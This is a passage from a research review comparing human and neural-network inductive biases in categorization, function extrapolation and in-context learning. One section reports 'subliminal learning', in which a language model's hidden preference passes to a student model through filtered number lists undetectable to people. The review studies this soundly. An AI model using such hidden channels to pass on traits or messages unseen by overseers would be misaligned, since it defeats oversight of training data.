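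However, the segment task has a solution that needs little memory. A person who knows that segment color matters could take one category at a time and remember a single color until an object in that category lacks it. There were 15 irrelevant colors, and a wrong color has only about a one in four chance of appearing in the next object of the category. On average, the person would have to try five colors, which would take roughly 30 trials per category, or 150 for all five categories. Participants had at least 300. Their failure suggests that effort or expectations mattered as well as memory. Malhotra and colleagues also mention effort as a reason people settle for one feature when they could learn two.

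Expectations could come from experience. Adults have spent their lives in a world where shape may be the best guide to what an object is, and studies have found that intensively teaching very young children new categories can give them a preference for shape. Experience could also explain why people missed features when there was no shape to learn. Objects move around, for example, so exactly where a colored spot appears in a person's view rarely shows what an object is.

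To test this explanation, the researchers used a ResNet-50 that had learned to prefer shape from Geirhos and colleagues' modified ImageNet pictures. After training on the new objects, it used shape more than the ordinary network did. But it still favored the second feature if that was more predictive, even when the researchers froze all but the last of its 50 layers. Malhotra and colleagues take this as evidence that networks don't reproduce what makes people keep looking for shape.

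Freezing the layers is a weaker test than it seems, because it preserves only the features that the network can detect. Gradient descent still learned from the new objects how much weight the last layer should give each feature. Experience may affect how people learn new categories as well as which features they can detect. Meta-learning can do the same for a network, so training one on many small tasks in which shape matters would be a fairer test.

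The ideal learner isn't a fair standard for judging people either, because it received shape, colors and sizes as a ready-made list of features. Its success shows that the images contained enough information for the task, but not that it was easy to find.

### Texture and shape in photographs

A test that Geirhos and colleagues published in 2019 popularized the idea that networks neglect shape. Each image combines the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a boat's shape with a chair's texture. A model's shape bias is the number of images it classifies by shape, divided by the number it classifies by either shape or texture. According to *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025), people choose the shape about 95% of the time, while ResNet-50 typically chooses the texture 70 to 80% of the time.

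More recent work suggests that the test exaggerates this difference. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that the texture fills the background as well as the object, so a network that adds up evidence from the whole image gets extra evidence of texture. People in the original experiment also answered by clicking on icons of object outlines, which may have encouraged them to think about shape.

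Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time from ordinary photographs and measured how much accuracy remained. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but mostly spares edges. They disrupted an object's overall shape by cutting the photograph into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffling the pieces. Shuffling a 6 × 6 grid also broke up local shapes, such as those of an object's parts.

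A ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% of its original accuracy when texture was reduced and 83% when overall shape was disrupted by dividing images into a grid and shuffling the pieces. With a finer grid, it kept only 28%. The shuffled pieces still had their texture, so a network that relied mainly on texture should have done much better. With the finer grid, people kept 76% of their accuracy, a ResNet-50 with modern training kept 62%, and a newer convolutional network, ConvNeXtV2, kept 65%. Models trained on images paired with text came closest to people overall.

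The filter left about half of the texture by the researchers' measure, so the experiment may understate how much networks depend on it. The researchers also chose mostly photographs that a ResNet-50 classified with high confidence. Even so, the results make it unlikely that texture alone explains how these networks recognize objects. The results also show that training can greatly reduce the gap between networks and people.

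Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, criticize the shape-bias score because a model that recognizes 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures gets the same score as one that recognizes 80% and 20%. The convolutional networks they tested had low recognition rates. When these networks could choose from all their usual labels, their top choice matched the shape in only 4% of the original test images, the texture in 21%, and neither in about three quarters.

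Kim and colleagues built a new test from 6,000 images with clearer shapes and textures. It scores a model by how high it ranks the correct label, with ½ for second place and ¼ for fourth. ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.49 on this test, where 0.5 means no preference, compared with 0.77 on the old one. Two families of large pretrained models, OpenCLIP and DINOv2, consistently preferred shape. However, the shapes and textures come from different categories, such as clocks and strawberries, so the test measures how well a model recognizes each kind of cue, not necessarily which one it would use when they conflict.

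Networks with the same design can also acquire different preferences from different training. Kim and colleagues compared 32 versions of ResNet-50 and found that training methods that distort texture or mix images increased the preference for shape. Other researchers have changed the training images in more unusual ways:

- *Learning More by Seeing Less* (2025) first trained networks on line drawings and then on color photographs. They chose shape more often than networks trained only on photographs.
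- *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) modeled its training images on how human vision develops.
- *The Shape of Events* (2026) used data from event cameras, which record changes in brightness and therefore emphasize edges. Its networks' choices moved close to people's, and scrambling the image hurt these networks more than an ordinary one.

A network's shape-bias score can rise without the network getting better at recognizing shapes. *Visual Anagrams* found that removing texture from the background of the test images raised the scores of ordinary networks by as much as special training did, even though the networks hadn't changed.

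These studies suggest that training data explain much of the difference between networks and people in texture and shape preference. But Malhotra and colleagues' experiments showed that a network can acquire a preference for shape and still differ from people when it learns new categories.

### Predictive patterns too faint to see

Photographs also contain predictive patterns too faint for people to notice. The mathematical model of Tsipras and colleagues did not show whether real photographs contain them. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). They call a feature non-robust if it helps predict the label but a small change to the image can make it misleading.

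They took a photograph, for example of a dog, and picked another category, such as "cat". They then changed the pixels very slightly until a trained network classified the photograph as a cat, and gave it the label "cat". To a person it still showed a dog, so the label looked like a mistake. After changing a whole training set in this way, they trained a new network on it and tested the network on ordinary photographs with correct labels. They did this with CIFAR-10 and with part of ImageNet:

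| Training images and labels | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on part of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Changed photographs, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Changed photographs, same new label for a whole category | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 has ten categories, so random guessing gives 10% accuracy. The last row is the most striking because every dog in the training set had the same wrong label. A network that learned what dogs look like to people would give ordinary dogs that label too. A network could classify ordinary photographs correctly only by learning the faint patterns.

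The researchers also did the reverse, making images that kept mainly the features used by a network trained to resist an adversary. Ordinary training on these images produced a network that was much harder to fool. The vulnerability therefore depended on the features in the training data as well as the training method.

Faint but useful patterns don't explain every adversarial image. In one reply, Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial images from which a network can't learn to classify ordinary photographs. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such images "adversarial bugs" and distinguishes them from images that exploit predictive features. In another reply, Gabriel Goh found that when the labels were random, robust features that had leaked into the new training set could account for a small part of the accuracy.

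People can also make some sense of adversarial images. In 2019, Zhenglong Zhou and Chaz Firestone asked people to guess which label a machine had given to such images, and people often guessed correctly. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers replied in 2020 that the agreement between people and machines was weak and depended heavily on the images and answer choices used. Many of the images in these studies had clearly visible patterns, so the results don't show that people can see the faint changes in Ilyas and colleagues' photographs.

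### Race in medical images

Networks can find information in medical images that doctors don't notice. Judy Gichoya and colleagues report in *Reading Race* (2021) that networks could easily predict patients' self-reported race from the pixels alone. The networks could do this with several types of image, including X-rays, and across different datasets and clinical tasks. Clinical experts can't easily identify race from such images, and the researchers knew of no reliable visual sign that would explain the result.

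The comparison with experts isn't entirely fair. The networks received the correct answer for every training image, whereas radiologists don't usually find out a patient's race or need it for a diagnosis. Nobody knows how well radiologists would do after practicing on thousands of images with feedback.

Gichoya and colleagues wanted to understand how medical AI could produce different results for different racial groups even though people assumed it had no information about race. They found that networks can be trained to predict race from medical images, which makes one explanation possible. If race correlates with a diagnosis in the training data, for example because some groups had less access to care, gradient descent can give weight to traces of race in the images. A radiologist who checked the same images would not notice. But the finding doesn't prove that a network trained to diagnose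 disease uses the same information.

### Traits hidden in lists of numbers

Some data contain patterns that neither people nor most other networks can detect. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect called subliminal learning. They instructed a language model, the teacher, to love owls and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They removed every answer that contained anything but numbers and trained a copy of the original model, the student, on the rest. When they asked the student about its favorite animal, it often named the owl.

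In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trace the effect to a single direction in the model's internal activity. They measured the average change in this activity caused by the instruction to love an animal. When they added this change to a model without the instruction, its numbers also passed on the preference. After they removed it from a teacher that had the instruction, the teacher's numbers passed on almost nothing.

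A simplified example shows how training on numbers can pass on a preference. Suppose the instruction to love cats raises an internal signal by 1, and each unit of this signal adds 2 to the model's score for "cat" and 0.1 to its score for certain numbers. A student can match the teacher's scores for those numbers by raising the same signal by 1, which also adds 2 to its score for "cat". It could instead adjust those scores directly, which would leave its preference for cats unchanged.

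The student's training method affects which of these happens. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) compared full fine-tuning, which can change every weight, with low-rank adapters, which restrict how the weights can change together. For a matrix of 1,000 × 1,000 weights, a rank-1 adapter learns two lists of 1,000 numbers and adds their product to the matrix, so it adjusts 2,000 numbers instead of a million. After training on 25,800 lists of numbers from a teacher with a preference for cats, the fully fine-tuned student named the cat as its favorite animal 3% of the time, compared with 87% for the student with a rank-1 adapter.

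Adding a penalty on the weights or using more examples also strengthened the effect. Feng and colleagues hypothesize that these methods lead to simpler solutions, and that a general preference for cats may be simpler to learn than many separate changes to the numbers. They expect the best amount of restriction to depend on how complex the teacher's preference is.

Researchers disagree about how robust subliminal learning is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) concluded that it is a fragile side effect of LoRA adapters, because it disappeared with full fine-tuning and was weak at very low and very high adapter ranks. Feng and colleagues found that low ranks worked well when they tuned the learning rate for each rank, and that full fine-tuning could also pass on a preference, though it needed far more data. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*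 (2026) notes that demonstrations usually use tens of thousands of examples.

Nief and colleagues' evidence that the effect depends on context is harder to dismiss. They trained one student model to continue number sequences from a teacher model with a preference for wolves. The student's training prompts included an instruction that began "You are ChatGPT". When they asked the student about its favorite animal with the same instruction, 98% of its answers mentioned wolves. That fell to 13% with no instruction and 1% with an instruction that named the model Qwen.

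*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that the effect is most consistent when the teacher and student come from the same model, though a preference can pass between different models when the training questions cover a wide range of subjects. In those cases, Feng and colleagues report, people and language models can often find subtle traces of the preference in the data. With lists of numbers, most of the pattern seems to be meaningful only to a model whose weights are close to the teacher's. People who miss it therefore aren't overlooking a general feature of the world, as they may be with the X-rays.

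### Turning a pattern into a hypothesis

People can sometimes identify a feature that a network uses and then test it as an explicit hypothesis. In 2024, the economists Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan published a procedure for doing this, which they applied to judges' decisions about which defendants to jail before trial. They trained a network to predict these decisions from defendants' mug shots, and the face alone accounted for up to half of the predictable variation. Neither demographic features such as race nor facial features already known to psychologists fully explained the result.

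To find out what the network was using, the researchers generated artificial faces and gradually changed them to raise or lower the predicted chance of jail. This exaggerated the relevant differences until people could see them. Participants compared pairs of these faces and described how they differed. Many said the faces with a lower predicted chance of jail looked better groomed.

This gave the researchers a hypothesis they could test without the network. Other participants rated real mug shots for grooming, and judges had released well-groomed defendants more often. The researchers then repeated the procedure to look for differences that grooming didn't explain. People now noticed that some faces looked wider or heavier, and judges had released these defendants more often too.

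The procedure works only if people can see and name the exaggerated difference. It suits faces, which people are used to describing, better than lists of numbers or the faint patterns in Ilyas and colleagues' photographs. The results also don't prove that grooming influences judges, since well-groomed defendants may differ from others in ways that a judge can observe but a photograph doesn't show. But once people have named the pattern, researchers can design an experiment that changes only a defendant's grooming.

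## Learning and extending numerical functions

In category learning, a learner chooses among a few labels, so very different ways of generalizing can produce the same answer. In function learning, each prediction outside the training range shows how the learner has extended the pattern.

Suppose the examples come from y = x²/100. The learner sees x-values of 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70, with answers of 9, 16, 25, 36 and 49, and then has to predict y when x is 90:

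| Way of extending the examples | Prediction at x = 90 |
|---|---|
| The true curve | 81 |
| A straight line with the curve's slope at 70 | 77 |
| A straight line through the last two examples | 75 |
| The straight line that best fits all five examples | 67 |
| The answer to the nearest example | 49 |
| The average of the five answers | 27 |
| A Gaussian-kernel method that expects zero before it sees any data | 7 |

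A learner could get all five examples right and still predict 81, 77, 75, 49 or 7. Only its inductive bias decides which.

### Which functions people learn easily

Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning*, list five well-established findings about people:

- They learn rising straight lines more easily than falling ones.
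- They learn rising lines faster than rising curves.
- They learn functions that only rise or only fall better than functions that change direction.
- They find cyclic functions, such as waves, harder than others.
- They predict more accurately between the training inputs than outside their range.

The dissertation *Interaction between prior knowledge and type of nonlinear relationship on function learning* also found that people learned straight lines more easily than power functions and other curves that only rise or only fall. Even people who had learned a training function very well tended to rely on prior knowledge when they extrapolated, so accuracy in training is a poor guide to what someone will predict outside the training range.

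### Extrapolation and the EXAM model

DeLosh, Busemeyer and McDaniel (1997), in *Extrapolation*, asked 108 students to learn how the amount of an unknown substance affected people's arousal. On each trial, one bar showed the amount, the student set the length of a second bar to predict the arousal, and a third bar showed the true value. Amounts could range from 0 to 100, but all 200 training trials used amounts between 30 and 70. The students then made 45 predictions without feedback, 15 each for amounts below, within and above the training range.

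Each student learned a straight line, an exponential curve that leveled off, or the quadratic curve y = 210 − (x − 50)²/12, which peaks in the middle of the training range. In the quadratic condition, every correct answer during training lay between 177 and 210, but the correct answer for an amount of 100 was about 2. Students who only repeated learned answers would never have given an answer below 177.

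The students extrapolated well beyond the answers they had learned, and their predictions followed the general shape of each function. However, they systematically predicted values that were too low for the line and too high for the two curves. Extrapolating in a straight line would produce the errors on the curves. At 70, the quadratic equals 177 and is falling by 3.3 per unit, so a straight line from there would reach 110 at 90, where the true value is 77. Individuals differed widely in the quadratic condition, and some followed the curve closely.

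To explain these results, DeLosh and colleagues proposed the extrapolation-association model, or EXAM. During training, EXAM only links inputs to answers. This associative part comes from *Learning Functional Relations Based on Experience With Input-Output Pairs*, by Busemeyer, Byun and colleagues, and extends ALCOVE from categories to quantities. On its own, the associative part can barely extrapolate, because it predicts by averaging learned answers.

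EXAM therefore adds a rule for responding to new inputs. It retrieves the answers for the nearest training input and its neighbors, calculates a slope from them, and extends the line to the new input. In the example with x²/100, the nearest training input to 90 is 70, whose answer is 49. The answer for 60 is 36, so the slope is 1.3 and the prediction is 49 + 20 × 1.3 = 75.

An EXAM learner forms no hypothesis about the function during training. It calculates a slope only when a new input requires one, and that slope describes the function only near the closest training example. EXAM matched the students' extrapolations better overall than the associative model alone or either of two models that learn a rule for the whole function.

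Later experiments found behavior that EXAM does not explain well. Some people learn to continue a wave, and some learn different functions for different parts of the range. In *Individual differences in learning and transfer*, McDaniel, Cahill and colleagues distinguish exemplar learners, people who focus on individual examples, from rule learners, who look for the regularity behind them. The two groups extrapolated differently, and the approach a person took was related to their working memory capacity.

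### Testing hypotheses about the form of a relation

Berndt Brehmer proposed in 1974 that people learn functions by testing hypotheses. They first look for a suitable kind of rule, such as a rising line, and then learn its parameters, such as how steeply the line rises. If people try rising lines first and turn to other shapes only when those fail, the theory explains why rising lines are easiest to learn.

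Roderick Seow, a psychologist at Carnegie Mellon University, notes that Brehmer's theory predicts a sudden change when a learner finds the rule, whereas most other models predict gradual improvement. He reports preliminary evidence of such changes in some participants. The dissertation on prior knowledge likewise found that people's hypotheses changed abruptly from one trial to the next. But EXAM outperformed a version of Brehmer's theory. People may test hypotheses during training and still extrapolate from nearby examples, or some people may do one and some the other.

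### Predicting from several cues

Brehmer developed his theory for tasks in which cues predict a quantity imperfectly. When there are several cues, people must also decide how much weight to give each one. Linear regression gives some weight to every cue that improves its fit, even slightly. People could instead rely on the best cue alone, or count all the cues equally.

Suppose a regression gives three cues weights of 4, 3 and 2. Option A is better on the first cue, and option B is better on the other two. The regression scores B higher, by 5 to 4. A person who counts the cues equally also chooses B, but a person who uses only the best cue chooses A. If the weights were 4, 2 and 1, the first cue would outweigh the other two combined, so using it alone would give the same choice as the regression whenever the options differed on it.

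Marcel Binz and colleagues had participants repeatedly use several cues to choose which of two options scored higher on a hidden quantity, and told them the answer after each choice. When participants knew which cues mattered most but not whether each cue raised or lowered the score, they relied on one cue. When they knew the direction of each cue but not its importance, they weighted the cues equally. When they knew neither, they used a weighted combination, much as a regression does.

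People therefore don't always use fewer cues than a regression. But the experiments without advance information had only two or four cues per option. In the amoeba experiments of Vong and colleagues, which had up to 16, a model that used one feature at a time described most people best. The tasks also differed in other ways, so the number of cues may not be the only reason for the different results.

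Jagadish and colleagues compared these strategies with ERMI, their transformer that learns from tasks written by a language model. They trained a separate version for each of the three conditions and measured how unevenly it weighted the cues with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all weights are equal. The coefficient was 0.34 when the importance of the cues was known, 0.07 when their direction was known, and 0.18 when neither was. The conditions fall in the same order for people. A learner that used only one cue would score 0.75 with four cues and 0.5 with two, so ERMI favored some cues without relying on just one. Networks trained on hand-designed tasks showed the same pattern, so the pattern doesn't depend on learning from realistic tasks.

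### When one person's answers train the next

A chain of learners can reveal a bias that is hard to see in one person. In *Iterated learning* (2007), Kalish, Griffiths and Lewandowsky arranged 288 students into 32 chains of nine. The first student in each chain learned 50 pairs of bar lengths drawn from a rising line, a falling line, a U-shaped curve or a random pairing. That student then predicted answers for 25 of these inputs and 25 new ones, and the next student learned from those predictions. The students did not know that their answers would train someone else.

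By the end, 28 of the 32 chains were producing a rising line, including most of those that started with random pairs. The other four were producing a falling line. Three of these were from the falling-line condition and one was from the random condition.

A small bias can have this effect because every learner applies it again. Suppose each student expects a slope of 1 and produces a slope 30% closer to 1 than the one in its training data. If the chain starts with a slope of −1, the first student produces a slope of −0.4 and the ninth produces a slope of 0.92.

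The prediction comes from a mathematical result about learners who use Bayes' rule. Each learner starts with a prior, which gives every possible function a probability. The learner updates these probabilities after seeing the data, then picks a function at random according to them. If all the learners share the same prior, the functions picked at the end of a long chain are distributed according to that prior, whatever data the first learner saw.

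The students saw each training pair only once, which gave their expectations more influence than long training would have. Chazelle and Wang (2016) prove in *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* that a chain can preserve what it learns about any discrete set of languages if the training sessions get slightly longer with each learner. Kalish and colleagues' chains are still strong evidence that people expect rising lines, but they can't show whether that expectation comes from experience or something else.

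### The human kernel

People don't always expect functions to be straight lines. In *The Human Kernel*, Wilson, Dann and colleagues (2015) showed people part of a curve and asked them to continue it, then looked for a Gaussian process that would extrapolate in the same way. A Gaussian process uses a kernel to specify how strongly a function's values at any two inputs are related. If people who predict a high value at one input also tend to predict a high value at another, the fitted kernel relates the values at those inputs strongly.

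Forty people continued a sawtooth and a series of steps. The researchers sorted the sawtooth answers into three groups, one of which clearly continued the pattern. Given the same sawtooth points, a Gaussian process with a flexible standard kernel soon returned to its prior mean, the value it predicts without data. On the steps, its predictions captured some of the structure but were overconfident.

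In another experiment, 20 people continued six curves from the same family, the last of which repeated the first. They predicted the repeated curve more confidently and more realistically than they had the first time, so they had learned something about the family from only a few examples. But they still overestimated how strongly distant points were related.

The fitted kernels summarize people's predictions but don't show how people made them. Wilson and colleagues treated different people's answers as samples from one distribution, an assumption they acknowledge is not entirely correct. People also had an advantage in the comparison with standard kernels, because they had seen many repeating shapes before and the Gaussian process had not.

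Other experiments suggest that people build complicated functions from simple parts. People learn curves made by adding and multiplying straight, wavy and smooth functions more easily than curves from a flexible kernel without such parts, as Segert and Cohen (2021) explain in *A Self-Supervised Framework for Function Learning and Extrapolation*.

### Why many networks continue in a straight line

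With a single number as input, a ReLU unit outputs zero on one side of some point and a sloped straight line on the other. A network with one hidden layer adds up many of these, so its output is a series of straight segments that bend wherever a unit switches on or off, and it continues as a straight line beyond the outermost bends.

This doesn't show how far outside the training range the last bend will be. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, prove that the predictions of very wide networks with one hidden layer, trained by gradient descent on squared error, approach a straight line along any direction away from zero. The deviation in slope shrinks in inverse proportion to the distance. In their experiments with networks of different depths and widths, the predictions became almost perfectly straight just outside the training data.

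If a ReLU network learned x²/100 accurately up to 70 and continued with the slope at 70, it would predict 77 at 90, where the true value is 81. If its last segment instead ran through the examples at 60 and 70, it would predict 75. The error grows quickly farther out. At 200, the true value is 400, but the line with the slope at 70 gives 231. Xu and colleagues found that ReLU networks also failed to extrapolate cosine and square-root functions.

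ReLU networks can extrapolate even a linear function poorly. Xu and colleagues proved that such a network will extrapolate one correctly if its training inputs cover every direction from zero, which for a network with one input means both positive and negative numbers. Their networks made much larger errors when some inputs were always negative or never varied. The researchers compare this to a set of photographs in which camels appear only in deserts, so some combinations of features are missing.

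Networks with other kinds of unit extrapolate differently. Networks with hyperbolic tangent units, whose output levels off at both ends, extrapolated well when the true function had the same shape. A two-layer network with units that square their input could extrapolate a quadratic function, but a four-layer one could not, because repeated squaring produces higher powers. Xu and colleagues trained all these networks by gradient descent, so the learning rule alone doesn't determine how a network extrapolates.

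### Why other methods return to a constant

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found a different pattern in networks that receive images or text. As inputs became less like the training data, the outputs often moved towards a constant. This constant was usually close to the best single answer to give regardless of the input. For squared error, that is the average training answer, which would be 27 in the x²/100 example. The pattern appeared across eight datasets and three loss functions, but there were exceptions, such as adversarial images.

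Each layer of a neural network multiplies its input by weights and adds constants. Training tunes the weights to patterns that are common in the training data. An unfamiliar image matches these patterns less well, so its signal shrinks as it passes through the later layers, and the constants determine most of the output. Suppose the constants alone produce an output of 27, and a familiar image adds 22. If an unfamiliar image adds a tenth as much, the output is about 29.

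Kang and colleagues used this tendency to make networks cautious. They trained networks to predict a reward of 1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. With ten equally common categories, a blind guess gets an average reward of 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5, so the best constant policy is to decline. As images became less familiar, the networks moved towards that policy.

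These results are compatible with Xu and colleagues' theorem. Making a single input number larger increases the output of the ReLU units that are already on, whereas rotating a picture or adding noise mainly makes it match the learned patterns less well. A network that learns a function of one number is therefore more likely to continue in a straight line than to return to a constant.

A Gaussian-kernel method returns to a constant for another reason. It predicts with a weighted sum of similarities to the training examples,

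prediction at x = Σ a<sub>i</sub> exp(−(x − x<sub>i</sub>)² / (2 × 10²)),

where x<sub>i</sub> is a training input, the method chooses each a<sub>i</sub> to fit the training answers, and 10 is the width of the kernel. The similarity is 1 at no distance, 0.61 at a distance of 10, 0.14 at 20 and 0.01 at 30. Fitted to the five examples of x²/100, the method predicts 30 at x = 80, 7 at 90 and 0.6 at 100.

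With a wider kernel, predictions still fall toward zero, but farther from the training data. With a width of 20, the prediction is 51 for an input of 90 and 2 for an input of 130. If a programmer subtracts the average training answer first and adds it back afterwards, predictions return to 27 instead of zero. Adding a linear part to the kernel lets the method continue a straight line beyond the training data.

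### Giving a transformer two extra biases

In *Beyond Transformers for Function Learning* (2023), Segert and Cohen tried to improve a transformer's extrapolation with two ideas from cognitive science. The first was a relational bottleneck, which gives the network only the differences between values. A line that runs 10, 13, 16 and one that runs 110, 113, 116 both have differences of 3, 3 and 6, so what the network learns about the first also applies to the second. The second was a learned attention window, which reduces the influence of distant points.

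The researchers trained each network on 320,000 noisy curves of 20 points. The curves were straight lines, sine waves or smooth random curves. The networks then predicted the next ten points of new curves, one at a time, with these mean squared errors:

| Network | All curves | Lines | Sine waves | Smooth random curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 0.545 | 0.109 | 0.213 | 1.501 |
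| With learned window | 0.415 | 0.368 | 0.056 | 0.810 |
| With relational bottleneck | 0.401 | 0.073 | 0.163 | 1.109 |
| With both | 0.365 | 0.069 | 0.085 | 1.063 |

The network with both biases had the lowest overall error, but the one with only the window did better on sine waves and random curves. That network also did worse on lines than on waves. With the relational bottleneck, lines were easier than waves, as they are for people. These tests used new curves from the three families used in training, so they don't show whether the networks could extend an unfamiliar kind of function. Segert and Cohen also didn't test people on the same curves.

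### Learning which functions are common

Jagadish and colleagues trained ERMI, which has no special design for functions, on about 10,000 function-learning tasks written by the language model Claude 2, such as predicting weight from calorie intake. About 75% of the functions were linear, 12% exponential, 7% quadratic and 6% periodic. Most of the linear functions increased and passed near the origin.

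ERMI reproduced all five findings about which functions people find easier to learn. For example, its mean squared error was lower on rising lines (0.53) than on falling ones (0.93), and lower on functions without cycles (1.04) than on cyclic ones (1.55). Like people, it also extended lines as if they passed closer to zero than they did, so some of its predictions were too low.

The researchers then used an experiment in which people saw 24 scatter plots and drew the function they thought had generated the points in each. When the points filled the plot, ERMI's predictions differed from people's drawings by a mean squared error of 0.017, compared with 0.026 for a similar network trained on hand-designed functions. When people had to extrapolate, the errors were 0.022 for ERMI and 0.042 for the other network. More realistic training tasks therefore brought a network's extrapolations closer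 to people's.

This is some of the best evidence that experience could produce the human preference for rising lines. As with ERMI's category tasks, Claude 2 may have built human expectations into these functions, but the researchers' comparison with 60 real datasets reduces this concern.

### Language models as function learners

Jagadish and colleagues report that ERMI predicted human behavior better than language models did when used directly. Akata, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*, tested how well language models learn functions, without comparing them with people. They gave three Qwen-3 models up to 49 noisy examples of a function and asked for the value at a new input. The models usually had lower errors than a method that copies the value of the nearest example. As the number of examples grew, their errors approached those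 of a Gaussian process with the correct kernel.

Outperforming the nearest-example method is weaker evidence of learning than coming close to the Gaussian process. Given the paper's variances, half of the variation in the answers was noise. Copying the nearest answer also copies its noise, so even with unlimited examples the nearest-example method would do no better than always answering zero.

Akata and colleagues also tested which kernel made the models' predictions most probable. Kernels for rough functions scored highest, even when the predictions came from a Gaussian process with a smooth kernel, so the measure was biased towards roughness. After a correction, some results shifted towards smoother kernels, but the models' predictions still fitted kernels that relate only nearby inputs better than kernels that also relate distant ones. People in Wilson and colleagues' study showed the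 opposite tendency, but the contrast is tentative because the participants continued drawn curves while the models read lists of numbers.

A chain of learners would allow a more direct comparison. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) adapts the method to language models by using each answer as an example for the next round. According to *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025), researchers have used this approach to measure models' expectations about causes, proportions and everyday quantities, but the paper doesn't list functions. The approach also requires a model to choose its answers at random according to their probability, rather than always giving the most probable one.

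### The same prediction for different reasons

For the function x²/100, EXAM and a ReLU network can both predict 75 at x = 90, where the true value is 81. Both would overestimate the quadratic curve that DeLosh and colleagues used. The network makes these errors because its units produce straight segments. With units of a different shape, the same learning rule would produce a different prediction. This can't fully explain how people extrapolate, since some of them continue a sawtooth or a wave when the examples suggest one. A plain ReLU network that learned the same curve as a function of x would still end in a straight line.

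An ordinary network also has no built-in preference for rising lines. If the training answers average zero and the starting weights are random, reversing the sign of every answer reverses the sign of the predictions, on average. A chain of such networks would therefore be as likely to end with a falling line as with a rising one, unlike the human chains.

ERMI is biased toward rising lines, and people may share this bias for the same reason, which is that such relations are common in everyday life. That would explain where the bias comes from, but not how people apply it. Someone who acquired it from experience could test rising lines first, as Brehmer proposed, or gradually adjust graded expectations. ERMI's close match to people's answers is consistent with both accounts.

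## Whether language models infer and state rules

Training by gradient descent involves no candidate rules, but the trained system might still infer a rule from a few examples and state it. Large language models are the obvious systems to test. Developers train them to predict the next word in large amounts of text, and users then give them instructions, examples and questions in a prompt. How a model generalizes from examples depends partly on whether they appeared in its training data or in the prompt.

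### Learning from training and learning from a prompt

Someone could teach a language model to classify mushrooms by fine-tuning it, or training it further, on two sentences. One describes a red, pungent mushroom as poisonous, and the other describes a white, odorless mushroom as edible. In this process, called in-weights learning, each training step changes the model's weights a little, until the model gives the right answers without seeing the sentences again.

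They could instead use in-context learning, putting the two sentences in a prompt and asking about a new mushroom straight away. This doesn't change the weights, so the model has no trace of the examples in the next conversation.

If the new mushroom is red and odorless, the examples don't determine the answer. A model could go by color, go by smell or treat the case as a tie, and it need not do the same thing in both situations.

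Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues compared the two kinds of learning with the partial-exposure test in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights* (2022). In the earlier example, this would mean that purple diamonds and purple circles are feps, green diamonds are daxes, and the transformer has to classify a green circle. The actual inputs were lists of random numbers, with 32 numbers for each feature, so neither feature was easier to detect.

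When the transformer had learned the labels in its weights, it always followed the feature that separated the categories, the equivalent of answering "dax". To study in-context learning, the researchers trained a transformer on many small tasks with new labels each time, so that it had to get the labels from the prompt. It could solve these tasks equally well by following one feature or by comparing whole objects. When the prompt contained the partial-exposure examples, this transformer chose the two labels equally often, as a learner that compares whole objects would.

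The in-weights result counts as rule-based under this test's definition, but it doesn't show that the weights contain a rule. A linear unit that still gives some weight to the irrelevant feature can also answer "dax".

Chan and colleagues then gave a language model with 70 billion weights a written version of the test, with words for colors and shapes and nonsense words as labels. Because the model might prefer one feature, they also used prompts in which color and shape predicted the label equally well, and there it leaned towards color. When only one feature, either color or shape, separated the categories, the model followed that feature more often than when both did, so its in-context learning was partly rule-based. This tendency was weaker in a model with 7 billion weights and almost absent in one with 1 billion.

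The researchers suggest that language contains many rule-like patterns and that only large models pick them up. In support, they trained a small transformer on artificial tasks that could be solved only by following one feature, and its in-context learning became rule-based. Making transformers larger without changing their artificial tasks had no such effect. But nobody varied the text that the language models learned from, so the role of language remains a hypothesis.

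### Varied and repetitive examples

Chan and colleagues decided in advance where a transformer would find the information it needed. In Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield's experiments, the learner could solve the same task either by discovering a rule or by memorizing which digit went with which image. The correct answer was the digit three steps clockwise from the copy of the query image, in a ring of seven images and seven digits. Participants knew that some rule determined the answer but not what it was, and they saw the correct digit after each response.

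People had 150 training trials. In the most varied training set, every query image was new. In the most repetitive one, one image was the query on 139 trials and two others were the query on the other 11. By the end of training, people were right about 86% of the time, regardless of which training set they had.

The tests without feedback told the groups apart. In the in-context test, the query was a new image with a copy in the ring, so only the rule could help. In the in-weights test, the query was an image from training with no copy in the ring, so only memory could help. Guessing gives 10%:

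| Training set | People, in-context test | People, in-weights test | Transformers, in-context test | Transformers, in-weights test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images equally common | 85.7% | 7.3% | about 100% | about 10% |
| One image on over 90% of trials | 17.0% | 97.4% | about 10% | nearly 100% |

Both kinds of learner switched from the rule to memory at about the same intermediate level of repetition. The researchers also showed people a familiar image whose copy in the ring pointed to a different digit than in training. People who had seen varied examples mostly followed the ring, while those who had seen repetitive ones mostly followed their memory. A second group of 120 people, tested after the researchers had registered their predictions, produced the same results.

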